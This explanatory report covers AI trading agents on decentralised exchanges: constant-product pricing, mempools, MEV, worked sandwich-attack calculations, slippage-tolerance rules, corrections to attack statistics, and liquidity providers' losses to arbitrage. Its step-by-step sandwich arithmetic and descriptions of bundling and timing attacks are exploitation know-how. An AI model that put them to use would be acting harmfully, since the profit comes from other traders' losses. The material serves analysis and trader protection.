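# AI trading agents in permissionless crypto markets: exploitation, protection and adaptation

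## What are permissionless crypto markets, and why might they punish incoherent agents?

A permissionless crypto market is run by programs on a public blockchain, and anyone can use it without an account, approval or identity check. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and keep in agreement by following common rules, so no single company holds the master record. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, also stores and runs programs called smart contracts. Some of these are decentralised exchanges (DEXs), where users swap one token for another. According to the documentation of Uniswap, a widely used DEX, permissionless design leaves "no ability to selectively restrict who can or cannot use it", whereas conventional finance often restricts access by geography, wealth and age.

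The absence of an identity check also lets software trade. Programmers have run trading bots on these exchanges for years, and they now use language models too. An AI trading agent is a system in which a language model or other learned model chooses trades that software then executes. Specialised bots in these markets compete to profit from careless orders, and bad trades usually aren't reversed. Permissionless markets are therefore a possible test of an old claim in decision theory, that others can take money with certainty from an agent whose preferences or probabilities contradict one another.

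### How a pool sets its price

A stock exchange matches buyers' orders with sellers' orders. Many DEXs instead use an automated market maker (AMM), an exchange program that quotes prices by formula from a pool of deposited tokens. The depositors, called liquidity providers (LPs), earn fees from people who trade against the pool.

Take a pool of 1,000 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, and 2,000,000 USDC, a token that the company Circle issues and pegs to the US dollar. The classic pricing formula is the constant-product rule:

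x × y = k

Here x and y are the pool's reserves of the two tokens, and a swap must leave their product k unchanged. In the example, k is 2,000,000,000. *Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020) defines the quoted price as the ratio of the reserves, which here is 2,000 USDC per ETH. If a trader pays in 20,000 USDC, the USDC reserve rises to 2,020,000, so the ETH reserve must fall to 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2,020,000, or about 990.10. The trader receives the difference, about 9.90 ETH.

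At the opening price the same money would have bought 10 ETH. The trader has paid an average of 2,020 USDC per ETH, 1% above the opening quote, and the pool now quotes about 2,040. Traders call this effect price impact. *Uniswap and Constant Product Market Makers (CPMM)*, a set of technical notes, derives the general formula from the rule. A payment of a USDC buys x·a ÷ (y + a) ETH, so the average price is (y + a) ÷ x. That price is 2,002 USDC per ETH for a payment of 2,000 USDC, and 2,200 for a payment of 200,000. The program would even fill an order for half the ETH in the pool, but the trader would have to pay 2,000,000 USDC, or 4,000 per ETH.

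Fees change the result only slightly. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) accounts for the fee by counting only a fraction γ of what the trader pays in. The rule becomes (x − b)(y + γa) = k, where b is the amount of ETH the trader receives. Uniswap v2 charged 0.30%, or 30 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), so γ was 0.997 and the 20,000 USDC would buy 9.87 ETH. The full 20,000 still goes into the pool, so k rises slightly with every trade, and that surplus belongs to the LPs. In newer versions of Uniswap, each LP chooses a price range, and the formula applies within it.

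The pool's program has no information about prices elsewhere. Suppose that ETH still trades at 2,000 on other exchanges after the swap. Ignoring fees, an arbitrageur (a trader who profits from price differences between markets) can buy 9.90 ETH elsewhere for about 19,802 USDC and sell it to the pool for 20,000, which returns the pool's price to 2,000. The profit of 198 USDC equals the first trader's loss to price impact. Adams and colleagues rely on such trades to keep the pool's price close to the market's, to within the fee. The next trader can therefore profit from an oversized order without knowing why the first trader placed it.

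### From the wallet to the final block

Who trades next depends on how a swap reaches the ledger. A swap starts in a wallet, which is a blockchain address and the key that authorises spending from it. The wallet's software writes the swap as a transaction. According to *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, a transaction contains the sender, the receiving address (for a swap, the exchange program), the amount of ETH, a serial number, limits on the fee, and a data field with instructions for the program. For the 20,000 USDC swap, those instructions would include the least ETH the trader will accept, say 9.85. The trader's slippage tolerance is the largest shortfall from the quoted amount that they agree in advance to accept, in this case the 0.05 ETH between 9.85 and the quoted 9.90.

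The sender then signs the transaction with the key. The documentation describes the sender's account as one that a human manages, but the signature proves only that the signer had the key, not that the signer was human or understood the transaction. The data field is a string of hexadecimal digits that hardly anyone can read, and Ethereum's developers call approving it unread "blind signing". They are adding descriptions that wallets can translate into plain sentences before the user signs.

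Every transaction also costs gas, Ethereum's charge for computation. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units. At the documentation's example price of 200 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), the sender pays 0.0042 ETH. Most of this is a base fee, which the network destroys, and the rest is a tip to the validator who includes the transaction. A swap costs more than a transfer because it runs more code.

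Once the wallet broadcasts the transaction, each computer that receives it checks the signature and the balance, then passes the transaction on. It then waits in the mempool, where anyone can see it before it enters a block, a batch of transactions added to the ledger. Cyfrin Updraft's *the lifecycle of a transaction*, part of a training course for programmers, compares the mempool to a waiting room. At this stage the trader's offer is signed and public, but nobody has filled it.

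Every 12 seconds, Ethereum selects one validator, an operator who has deposited ETH as security, to propose the next block. Validators can choose the transactions themselves, but most leave this to specialists called block builders, the crypto investment firm Paradigm (2025) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Builders take transactions from the mempool and from bundles that searchers send them privately, look for the arrangement that pays most, and bid to have their block used. The validator accepts the highest bid after seeing only a cryptographic commitment to the block's contents, so it cannot copy a profitable trade and keep the proceeds. The builder publishes the full block afterwards.

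For now, this auction runs on software outside Ethereum's rules. The Glamsterdam upgrade would write the division between proposers and builders into the protocol (Chowdhary, *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*, 2026). Ethereum's developers have since set its activation on a test network for 15 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*, 2026), but have not set a date for the main network.

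The order of transactions within a block is worth money. If two traders each send 20,000 USDC to the example pool, the first receives 9.90 ETH and the second 9.71, a difference worth almost 400 dollars. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Operators of bots that look for this profit are called searchers. Some MEV comes from useful work. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, says that arbitrage keeps prices correct across exchanges. It describes sandwich attacks, in which a searcher buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it, as plainly bad for users.

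The swap takes effect when the block joins the chain. As more blocks follow, validators vote to mark the block "justified" and then "finalized". According to *Transactions*, only an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars could alter a finalized block.

### What card payers and shareholders have

A buyer who pays by credit card in the United States has 60 days from the statement to notify the bank in writing of a billing error. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* gives late delivery and delivery of the wrong quantity as examples of such errors. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, does not require the cardholder to approach the merchant first. If the complaint succeeds, the bank can recover the payment from the merchant's side through a chargeback. A buyer who accepted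 the goods but finds their quality poor cannot use the billing-error procedure.

Shareholders have different protections. US stock exchanges can cancel trades at prices far from the prevailing market under rules for "clearly erroneous" executions, so a trader who misplaces a decimal point may not have to bear the loss. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, also requires them under *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". Brokers cannot transfer this duty to anyone else, and those that do not review execution order by order must review its quality at least quarterly.

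A second US rule bars exchanges from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. The SEC has proposed dropping it. In *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026), FINRA asks brokers how they would adjust and says the duty of best execution would still apply.

The example pool offers none of this. Its program would sell ETH at 4,000 to a trader who could have bought it at 2,000 from another pool, because it has no instruction to check prices elsewhere. Nobody can cancel the sale afterwards, because Uniswap's core contracts give no party the power to pause them or reverse a trade. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, draw the same contrast for payments. A bank can often undo a transfer to the wrong recipient, while a transfer on a blockchain is generally permanent, with a few exceptions such as tokens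 whose issuer can freeze them. Traders who want a substitute, such as software that compares pools before it sends an order, have to buy or build it themselves.

Laws against fraud still apply to people who trade in permissionless crypto markets, but regulators lack a convenient place to enforce them. In conventional finance, banks and brokers serve as checkpoints because every payment passes through one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) explains that financial regulation of blockchains has applied mainly to on-ramps and off-ramps, the businesses that exchange crypto for ordinary money. A swap between two tokens goes through neither, and the party that gains from it may be known only by an address.

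### Coherence, money pumps and Dutch books

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its preferences and probabilities satisfy the axioms of expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as though it had given every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Transitivity, the axiom that matters most for trading, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B to keep that preference when both options carry the same chance of being replaced by a third. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could offset them. The agent's probabilities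 must also not be negative, and those of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

An agent can be coherent in this sense and still trade very badly. Its preferences and beliefs may be consistent even if it badly misjudges the price of ETH or wants to own a worthless token forever.

The standard argument for coherence is that incoherence costs money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1% of its wealth for each switch to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then holds what it began with and is about 3% poorer (0.99³ ≈ 0.970). Its preferences give it no reason to stop, and after 23 rounds of these three trades it has lost half its wealth. Philosophers dispute whether an agent that foresaw the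 whole series would accept the first trade.

On a DEX, the money pump would work without an adversary. An agent that cycled its funds through three pools, each charging a 0.30% fee, would lose about 0.9% per cycle to the liquidity providers, before gas and price impact.

A Dutch book does the same for probabilities. It is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. If an agent gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it does not. The two tickets cost 1.20 and exactly one of them pays, so the agent is certain to lose 0.20. If both probabilities were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1. With only these two tickets on offer, the agent avoids a certain loss only if its probabilities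 sum to 1.

### The hypothesis

Philosophers imagine a coherent bookmaker with unlimited patience, and permissionless markets come closer than most places to supplying one. Searchers scan every public transaction, and some of their bots work without any model of what a transaction is for. The Ethereum documentation describes "generalized frontrunners", which copy any pending transaction, replace the sender's address with their own, simulate the result and, if it makes a profit, submit the copy with a higher fee.

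The hypothesis is therefore that incoherent agents in a market with no protections and many adversaries should lose money, and then adapt or disappear. On a blockchain, an agent can literally disappear from the market, because a wallet that cannot pay for gas cannot send a transaction, although its owner can refill it.

The prediction holds only if the agent's incoherence shows up in its orders, since bots can't read preferences; the gain from exploiting it exceeds the cost of gas and of competing with other searchers; and the loss reaches someone able to change the agent's behaviour. Permissionless markets lack best execution duties and chargebacks, which guard against bad prices and failed deliveries. Their absence plainly exposes a careless trader, but it is less obvious that it exposes an incoherent one any more than an ordinary brokerage account would. A broker who fills a client's three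 circular orders at the best available prices has satisfied the duty of best execution, and the client still ends up poorer by three commissions.

Evidence on these points would have to come from a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher expose some people to a condition and not others, so that an observer can compare the results. Permissionless markets are very useful for this because the ledger is public and anyone can reconstruct each completed trade. However, traders choose these markets rather than being assigned to them at random, and they differ from people who keep an ordinary brokerage account. Losses are also harder to attribute than to measure, because addresses are pseudonymous, one operator can hold hundreds of them, and, as Marino and Juels point out, an AI agent's activity may be hard to tell from a human's.

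The same caution applies to the word "agent". Developers can now quickly give a language model a wallet; Marino and Juels cite AgentKit, from the exchange company Coinbase, among other toolkits. Allen and colleagues reject the claim, often made by promoters of such products, that a wallet makes an AI system autonomous. They say a system has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following a fixed program, and execution autonomy if outsiders cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides automation, the ability to pay and trade without a human approving each step, but neither kind of autonomy. Conventional financial systems can offer automation too.

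The operator can still switch off the server, rewrite the prompt, replace the model or lower the slippage tolerance. If a losing wallet starts to trade better, one of these changes may be the reason, but the ledger records only the trades.

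## How does a sandwich attack work, and what does a careless slippage setting cost?

Anyone who watches the mempool can read the minimum number of tokens a trader has agreed to accept. In a sandwich attack, a searcher buys the same token first, which raises the price until the victim gets only that minimum, and then sells as soon as the victim has bought.

### The attack step by step

In the example pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, suppose that a victim spends 20,000 USDC. The quote is 9.90 ETH. With a slippage tolerance of 1%, the victim signs for at least 9.80 ETH. Ignoring fees, the attack runs as follows:

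1. The attacker spends 10,126 USDC and receives 5.04 ETH, which raises the pool's price from 2,000 to about 2,020 USDC per ETH.
2. The victim's 20,000 USDC buys 9.80 ETH, exactly the signed minimum, and raises the price to about 2,061.
3. The attacker sells the 5.04 ETH for 10,328 USDC.

The attacker ends 202 USDC ahead. The victim has 0.10 ETH less than the quote, worth about 200 USDC.

The attacker can calculate the first purchase exactly. If the pool holds y USDC, the victim pays v and the attacker pays a, the constant-product rule gives the victim k·v ÷ ((y + a)(y + a + v)) ETH. Setting that equal to the victim's minimum gives a = 10,126. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, derive the resulting profit for a tolerance s, again without fees:

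profit = s·v·(y + v) ÷ (y + s·v)

When the trade is small relative to the pool, this is close to s × v, the tolerance times the amount spent. The table shows the result for three tolerances, and its last column adds Uniswap v2's 0.30% pool fee.

| Victim's tolerance | Attacker's first purchase (USDC) | Victim receives (ETH) | Profit without fees (USDC) | Profit after pool fees (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
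| 0.5% | 5,044 | 9.85 | 101 | 70 |
| 1% | 10,126 | 9.80 | 202 | 140 |
| 5% | 52,215 | 9.41 | 1,009 | 698 |

A sandwich attack can work even when the victim's preferences are consistent. A trader who would rather accept 9.80 ETH than risk a failed transaction offers the attacker the same 200 USDC.

The attacker also has to place one trade directly before the victim's and one directly after it. Bots used to do this by bidding up their gas fees and hoping that miners, who then did the job validators do now, sorted transactions by fee. Flashbots, a company that builds software for the MEV market, later let bots send miners a bundle with the victim's transaction already placed between the attacker's two. Heimbach and Wattenhofer called attacks made this way "virtually risk-free", and later data support this. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) counted 1.79 million sandwiches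 of public Ethereum orders between July 2023 and June 2026. In 98.9% of them, the attacker got back more than it had put in, before gas.

An attacker can sometimes sandwich an order without seeing it. On Base, a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, pending transactions are not public. Heimbach and colleagues found three wallets there that sold a similar amount of ETH roughly every two minutes, each time for a different token, more than 230 times. A bot used this pattern to buy each token a block or two before the wallets' trade and sell it a block or two after. Any program that trades on a regular schedule is vulnerable to this, but the bot's gross profit was only $206 from 239 attempts, about half of which succeeded.

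### Why small orders are rarely worth attacking

At 1% tolerance, pool fees take about 60 of the attacker's 202 USDC, because the attacker pays 0.30% on each trade. Gas matters less than it used to. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on Flashbots' public forum, puts the gas for an attacker's two swaps in March 2026 at $1.22. The attacker usually also has to pay a block builder, to outbid other searchers who have seen the victim's trade.

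If the victim spends 1,000 USDC instead of 20,000, still with 1% tolerance, the attacker has to move the price just as far to push the trade to its limit. That again takes about 10,100 USDC in each direction and 60 USDC in fees. But the gain before fees is only 10 USDC, so the attack loses about 50 USDC.

A smaller first purchase would not make the attack profitable. The victim's order raises the price by about 2v/y, so the attacker earns roughly that fraction on each USDC put in and pays 0.6% in fees. In the example pool, a sandwich loses money at any slippage tolerance unless the victim spends more than about 6,000 USDC, which is 0.3% of the pool's USDC. In a pool with only 20,000 USDC, the fee would protect only orders below about 60 USDC. Buyers of obscure new tokens are so exposed because those tokens trade in shallow pools, where an ordinary purchase is a large share of the reserves.

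### Price impact, slippage and slippage tolerance

Traders often use "slippage" for three different things. The first is price impact, which the trader can know before signing because the quote of 9.90 ETH already includes it.

Slippage is the difference between the quote and the result. *Don't Let MEV Slip* (2023) defines it in basis points as

slippage = −10,000 × (realised price ÷ quoted price − 1)

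so that a negative number is a loss. The victim was quoted an average of 2,020 USDC per ETH and paid 2,040, a slippage of about −101 basis points. The same paper separates adversarial slippage, which comes from attacks such as this one, from collision slippage, which happens when unrelated trades reach the pool first.

Slippage tolerance, which the trader sets, limits slippage from either source but does not affect price impact. A trader who sends a huge order to a shallow pool with a tolerance of 0.1% will get a price within 0.1% of the quote, but the quote itself will be terrible because it already includes the price impact.

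An older paper, *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2020), calls price impact "expected slippage" and the later price movement "unexpected slippage".

### A rule for choosing the tolerance

A tolerance of zero would stop every sandwich, but it would also stop the trade whenever anyone else bought first. If two traders each send 20,000 USDC to the example pool, the second can get only 9.71 ETH, so with 1% tolerance the second trade fails even though nobody attacked it. A failed transaction still costs gas, which Heimbach and Wattenhofer estimate at about a quarter of the normal amount, and the trader then has to try again at a new price.

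Traders tend to raise their slippage limit after several orders fail. In 2023, new joke tokens were so volatile that orders at the default setting kept failing. Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the Gnosis blockchain, told DL News that traders raised their tolerance in response, which got them "slaughtered by sandwich bots".

Heimbach and Wattenhofer turn the choice into a calculation with two thresholds. The first is the tolerance below which no attack can pay. An attacker has to buy gas for two swaps and cannot gain more than the victim loses, so a trade of value v is safe if

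s < 2b ÷ v

where b is the gas cost of one swap. At their assumed cost of $4, a $100 trade is safe up to 8%, a $1,000 trade up to 0.8% and a $10,000 trade up to 0.08%.

The second threshold is the tolerance at which failures cost as much as an attack would:

s = p ÷ (1 − p) × (0.375·b ÷ v + E)

Here p is the chance that the trade fails at tolerance s, and E is the average price movement against the trader when it fails. The factor 0.375 is the sum of the 25% of gas that a failed swap wastes and the 12.5% by which Ethereum's base fee can rise from one block to the next. The term p ÷ (1 − p) accounts for repeated failures. A trader's software can estimate p from the pool's last 2,000 blocks, or about seven hours of trading.

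If the second threshold is below the first, the trader should set the tolerance just under the first, where attacks don't pay and failures are cheap. Otherwise no setting avoids both costs, and the trader should use the second threshold. In the paper's data, this happened only with the largest trades tested, which were $100,000.

They compared the rule with Uniswap's fixed setting at the time, 0.5%, by simulating one trade in every block over 120,000 blocks of January 2021. For the main USDC–ETH pool, the average costs per trade come to these amounts:

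| Size of trade | Cost at a fixed 0.5% | Cost under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.02 | less than $0.01 |
| $10,000 | $51 | $1.44 |
| $100,000 | $501 | $32 |

For $10,000 trades, the fixed setting led to 253 failed trades and 119,747 attacks, while the rule led to 6,814 failures and no attacks. Nearly 6% of traders would have had to try again, but the rule would have saved about $50 a trade, many times the cost of retrying.

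However, those savings are an upper bound, because the simulation counts a trade as attacked whenever its tolerance is worth more than the attacker's gas, leaving out pool fees. By the arithmetic above, a 0.30% fee alone protects a $10,000 order in any pool with more than about $3.3 million on each side. But the fixed setting cost the most in pools too shallow for the fee to help.

Cheaper gas has also lowered the rule's first threshold. When gas for two swaps costs $1.22, a $1,000 trade is safe from attack only if its slippage tolerance is below 0.12%, and the 20,000 USDC purchase only if it is below 0.006%. Ethereum traders now depend much more than in 2021 on pool fees, or on keeping their orders out of the public mempool, for protection.

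### What wallets, exchanges and agent toolkits choose by default

Most people never calculate a slippage tolerance, so they trade with the default. Uniswap's web app now sets it automatically between 0.5% and 5%, based on network costs and the size of the swap, the two quantities in Heimbach and Wattenhofer's first threshold. Uniswap has been inconsistent about the lower end, giving the web app's usual range as 0.1% to 5% in September 2025. Its wallet app uses a range of 0.5% to 5.5% and doesn't allow custom settings above 20%. Sushi's *settings for swap*, a help page from a rival exchange, still gives a single default of 0.5% for every trade.

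The minimum tolerance matters most for large trades. At March 2026 gas prices, a 0.5% tolerance is worth more than the attacker's gas cost on any trade above about $244. With a 0.1% minimum, that threshold would be $1,220.

AI agents get their default slippage settings from the toolkits that connect them to exchanges. Base's published instructions tell an agent to use the automatic setting if the user has not specified one. The agent may proceed at a tolerance of up to 1%. Above 1%, it should mention the figure and ask the user to confirm. Above 5%, it should warn that the trade is a likely target for a sandwich attack, and above 20%, it must not submit the order until the user has confirmed the exact number again.

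This is a sensible way to limit the worst mistakes, but the percentages don't depend on the size of the trade. An agent that follows them may send a $20,000 order at 1% slippage without a warning, though an attacker could take up to $200, but must warn the user about a $10 order at 10%, where an attacker could gain at most about a dollar, less than the gas fee. Heimbach and Wattenhofer found the same fault in Uniswap's warnings in 2021. Uniswap warned people with $10 and $100 trades that bots might front-run them, even at settings where no attack could have been profitable.

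The warnings also work only if a person is there to read them. An operator who wants an agent to trade overnight must either approve a range of settings in advance or remove the confirmation step, and the exchange's program will accept the order in both cases.

### How much sandwich attacks take on Ethereum

Philip Daian and colleagues introduced the idea of MEV in *Flash Boys 2.0*, which first circulated in 2019 and described bots bidding against each other for position in a block. Zhou and colleagues later studied sandwich attacks and found that most Uniswap traders in their data had left their slippage tolerance at about 1%, the default at the time. They also ran 40 trial attacks in a quiet market on an uncongested network, and only one failed. According to figures cited by Heimbach and Wattenhofer, sandwich attackers earned at least 64,217 ETH between May 2020 and May 2021 and hit more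 than 84,000 Uniswap transactions in April 2021.

The best-known recent figures come from EigenPhi, a company that tracks MEV. In its data, monthly extraction on Ethereum fell from about $10 million in November 2024 to about $2.5 million in October 2025. Dubey's *Ethereum Price Prediction*, an article on the news site Coinspeaker, cites EigenPhi and Cointelegraph Research for totals of more than 95,000 attacks and nearly $60 million in losses over those twelve months.

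The $60 million loss fits the monthly figures, but 95,000 attacks can't be right as a total for the year. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) confirmed 117,581 attacks on public orders in November and December 2024 alone. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* quotes profits from EigenPhi's own dashboard of $4.749 million over 30 days in early 2026, at about $76 an attack, which implies some 62,000 attacks. A $60 million loss over 95,000 attacks would also average more than $600 each, several times the average victim's loss on that dashboard. The 95,000 figure is probably a count from a sample or a single busy month that later articles mistook for the yearly total.

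Even careful counts depend heavily on the definition. A program that looks for a purchase, someone else's purchase and then a sale will also pick up market makers that trade constantly in both directions. Heimbach and colleagues therefore count a bot only if it has made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them were profitable, and sandwiches make up at least a quarter of its swaps. That gives the total of 1.79 million. Raising the last threshold to a third of swaps would reduce the total to 0.76 million, mainly because one very large bot would drop out. Lowering it to a tenth would increase the total to 2.74 million.

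False positives are worst on the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined suspected sandwich attacks on these networks from January to September 2025. The median net profit was close to zero, and they conclude that most of the suspected attacks were not real sandwiches.

Detectors also miss some sandwich attacks. Flashbots has noted that detection seems to have dropped when jaredfromsubway.eth, a leading sandwich bot, moved to a new contract that more often uses other people's trades to shift the price. Some of the apparent decline in sandwiching may therefore be due to detectors missing more attacks.

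### Three trades that made up 99% of the profit

Another weakness of dollar totals is that they require pricing tokens that rarely trade. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* looks at a 30-day period that included 9 to 11 March 2026, for which EigenPhi's dashboard showed $4.749 million in profits for sandwich bots. Three attacks accounted for $4.70 million of that total, and the dashboard's profit figures for all three were wrong.

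In the largest case, the bot routed part of its sale through pools of a nearly worthless token called COW. One swap exchanged half a dollar for about a ten-billionth of a COW, which implied a price of $5 billion per token. The dashboard applied that price to the 0.000473 COW the bot still had and recorded a profit of $2.36 million. The two victims together lost at most about $113, assuming the token one of them bought was worthless.

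The dashboard showed the second attack as a $1.79 million loss for a person who had spent $1.44. The token's contract took 90% of every transfer, and the dashboard credited the bot with tokens it had never received. The bot gained $1.22 on its trades and spent $1.22 on gas. In the third attack, a bot bought 270 ETH worth of a token that had traded only four times before, then sold nearly all of it. The dashboard left out the sale and reported a profit of $545,000, when the actual profit was 19 cents.

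Correcting the three reduces the average profit per attack from $76 to less than a dollar, and the average loss per sandwiched trade from $98 to $22. Total losses fall from 1.53 to 0.37 basis points of all trading on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges. Corrected losses for the 30 days come to roughly $1.4 million, and the bots paid out nearly all of that in fees and tips.

The corrected share still understates what a careless trader can lose. According to the same post, 95% of trading volume now goes through private routes, which most sandwich bots can't see. If nearly all the losses fall on the remaining 5%, public orders lose about 7 basis points on average, or $7 on a $10,000 trade. That average includes many public orders that were too small to attack, so the orders that were attacked lost more.

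Flashbots has an interest in the answer because it built the bundle channel that made sandwiching reliable and promotes Flashbots Protect, a service that hides orders from the public mempool. *No Place to Hide* also has an author who works there. The direction of any bias is hard to judge, since a low estimate would reassure the banks and regulators mentioned in the forum post, while a high one would advertise Protect. The three corrections rest on public transactions that anyone can look up, but they don't cover EigenPhi's earlier months, in which nobody has shown a similar error or ruled one out. A single mispriced trade of $2 million would have made up most of the October 2025 total.

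### Solana

The largest losses are now on Solana, a faster blockchain with its own currency, SOL. Solana has no public mempool, and software sends each transaction directly to the validators who will produce the next few blocks. Heimbach and colleagues still found 28.0 million sandwiches there between July 2023 and June 2026, by 8,631 bots. The bots made $383 million before fees and $345 million after fees. The pre-fee total averages $10.6 million a month, more than seven times the corrected Ethereum figure for March 2026, although the Solana average includes busier years. Half of the attacks made $3.22 or less before fees.

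In one of the larger attacks, a bot spent 6.7 SOL on a token in a shallow pool, and three other buyers followed it in the same block. The bot sold 71% of its tokens at once for 18.8 SOL, then sold the rest in nine steps over the next 120 blocks. It finished with 27.5 SOL, about four times what it had spent.

Max Resnick, lead economist at the Solana software developer Anza, said in 2025 that the sandwiching rate was "way down", according to Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks 'way down'*. Kubinec's mid-2025 newsletter *The bull is tired* cited figures from the tracking site sandwiched.me showing that sandwich attacks took 17,000 SOL, or about $2.4 million, in 30 days, less than the site had shown in May.

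Heimbach and colleagues also find that attacks fell, but by less than "way down" suggests. Attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day in early 2024, just before Jito, which makes validator software, closed a feed that had shown pending transactions to searchers. After the closure, attacks averaged 41,000 a day until January 2025, about 26,000 for most of 2025, and just under 21,000 from October 2025 to June 2026.

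The attacks also became harder to spot. Through most of 2024, more than 80% of them consisted of three consecutive transactions in one block. Since October 2025, 96% have spanned more than one block. Some attackers also buy with one account and sell with another, or split the sale into parts, so any tracker that matches a single purchase with a single sale by the same account misses them.

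## What do passive liquidity providers lose to arbitrageurs?

Liquidity providers also lose money to bots, even if they never send an order. An AMM changes its price only when someone trades with it. When ETH rises on other exchanges, the pool keeps selling ETH below the market price until arbitrageurs have bought enough to bring the pool's price up to date. When ETH falls, the pool pays more than the market price for ETH until arbitrageurs have sold it enough. The liquidity providers bear the loss in both cases.

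Professional market makers on stock exchanges run the same risk, so they race to cancel old quotes before faster traders reach them. An AMM is like a market maker that never cancels its quotes. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022) calculated the resulting loss to liquidity providers in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*.

### One price jump

Suppose ETH jumps from 2,000 to 2,200 USDC on other exchanges while the example pool still holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. Ignoring fees, an arbitrageur buys 46.54 ETH from the pool for 97,618 USDC, or about 2,098 USDC each, and this raises the pool's price to 2,200. The arbitrageur sells the ETH elsewhere for 102,382 USDC and makes 4,765 USDC.

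Ko and Jeong (2026), in *Partially Active Automated Market Makers*, give a short formula for this profit. Scaled to a pool with y USDC, it is

profit = y × (√p − 1)²

where p is the new price divided by the old one. For small moves, the profit grows with the square of the move, so a jump twice as large costs the LPs about four times as much.

The LPs have still gained in dollar terms, because the pool is now worth 4,195,235 USDC instead of 4,000,000. If they had kept the same tokens in a wallet, those tokens would be worth 4,200,000 USDC.

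### Impermanent loss and loss-versus-rebalancing

Traders call this shortfall against holding the tokens "impermanent loss", because it disappears if the price returns to where it started. Loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR) instead compares the pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at the current market price. In the example, that portfolio sells 46.54 ETH at 2,200, while the pool sells the same amount at 2,098.

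After one jump, the two measures are equal. They separate when the price moves again:

| Price of ETH | Impermanent loss (USDC) | LVR (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 2,200 | 4,765 | 4,765 |
| 2,000 → 2,200 → 2,000 | 0 | 9,307 |
| 2,000 → 2,200 → 2,420 | 20,000 | 9,762 |

In the second row, the pool ends with the same tokens it began with, yet arbitrageurs have made 9,307 USDC. The LPs could have made that money themselves by selling at 2,200 and buying back at 2,000. In the third row, about half of the impermanent loss comes from selling some ETH before it rose further. The LPs would have had this loss even if they had sold at market prices. The other half comes from selling below the market price.

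If ETH is a fair bet at 2,200, impermanent loss and LVR both average 9,524 USDC over the two longer paths. But impermanent loss also depends on the start date and ignores everything between the first and last days, so Milionis and colleagues recommend LVR for judging how well a pool does as a market maker. However, Alexander, Lambert and Fritz (2025) point out in *Impermanent loss and Loss-vs-Rebalancing II* that a pool design that eliminated LVR would not protect its LPs from a large impermanent loss.

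### The rate of loss

Let V(P) be the value of the pool when ETH costs P, and let σ be the volatility of ETH, the standard deviation of its percentage price changes over a day or a year. Without fees, the pool loses money to arbitrageurs at the rate

−½ × σ² × P² × V''(P)

The slope V'(P) equals the amount of ETH in the pool, so when the price rises by a small amount dP, the pool sells −V''(P) × dP of ETH. The average sale price is halfway between the old price and the new one, so the pool receives dP ÷ 2 less per ETH than the new price. Multiplying this shortfall by the amount sold gives a loss of −½ × V''(P) × (dP)². Over a short period, (dP)² averages σ²P² times the length of the period, so the average loss per unit of time is −½ × σ²P² × V''(P).

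A constant-product pool holds √(k/P) ETH and √(kP) USDC, so V(P) = 2√(kP) and V''(P) = −½ × √k ÷ P^1.5. Substituting this gives a rate of ¼ × σ² × √(kP), or

σ² ÷ 8

as a share of the pool's value. At a daily volatility of 5%, the loss is 0.0025 ÷ 8, about 3.1 basis points a day. That is 1,250 USDC a day for the example pool, or roughly 11% of its value a year. ETH has lately been calmer. Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis (2026), in *Active Liquidity On Chain*, put its volatility at 60% a year between September 2025 and August 2026, which would bring the loss down to 4.5%.

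In newer versions of Uniswap, an LP who chooses a narrow price range can supply the same liquidity with less capital. While the price stays in that range, the LP loses the same dollar amount to arbitrageurs, so the loss is a larger percentage of the deposit. Fee income relative to the deposit rises by the same factor.

### How fees and faster blocks reduce the loss

With a 0.30% fee, an arbitrageur gains nothing from a price difference smaller than 0.30%. On the jump to 2,200, the fee would only reduce the profit from 4,765 USDC to about 4,475. But most price changes between two blocks are far smaller, and many reverse before they are worth trading on.

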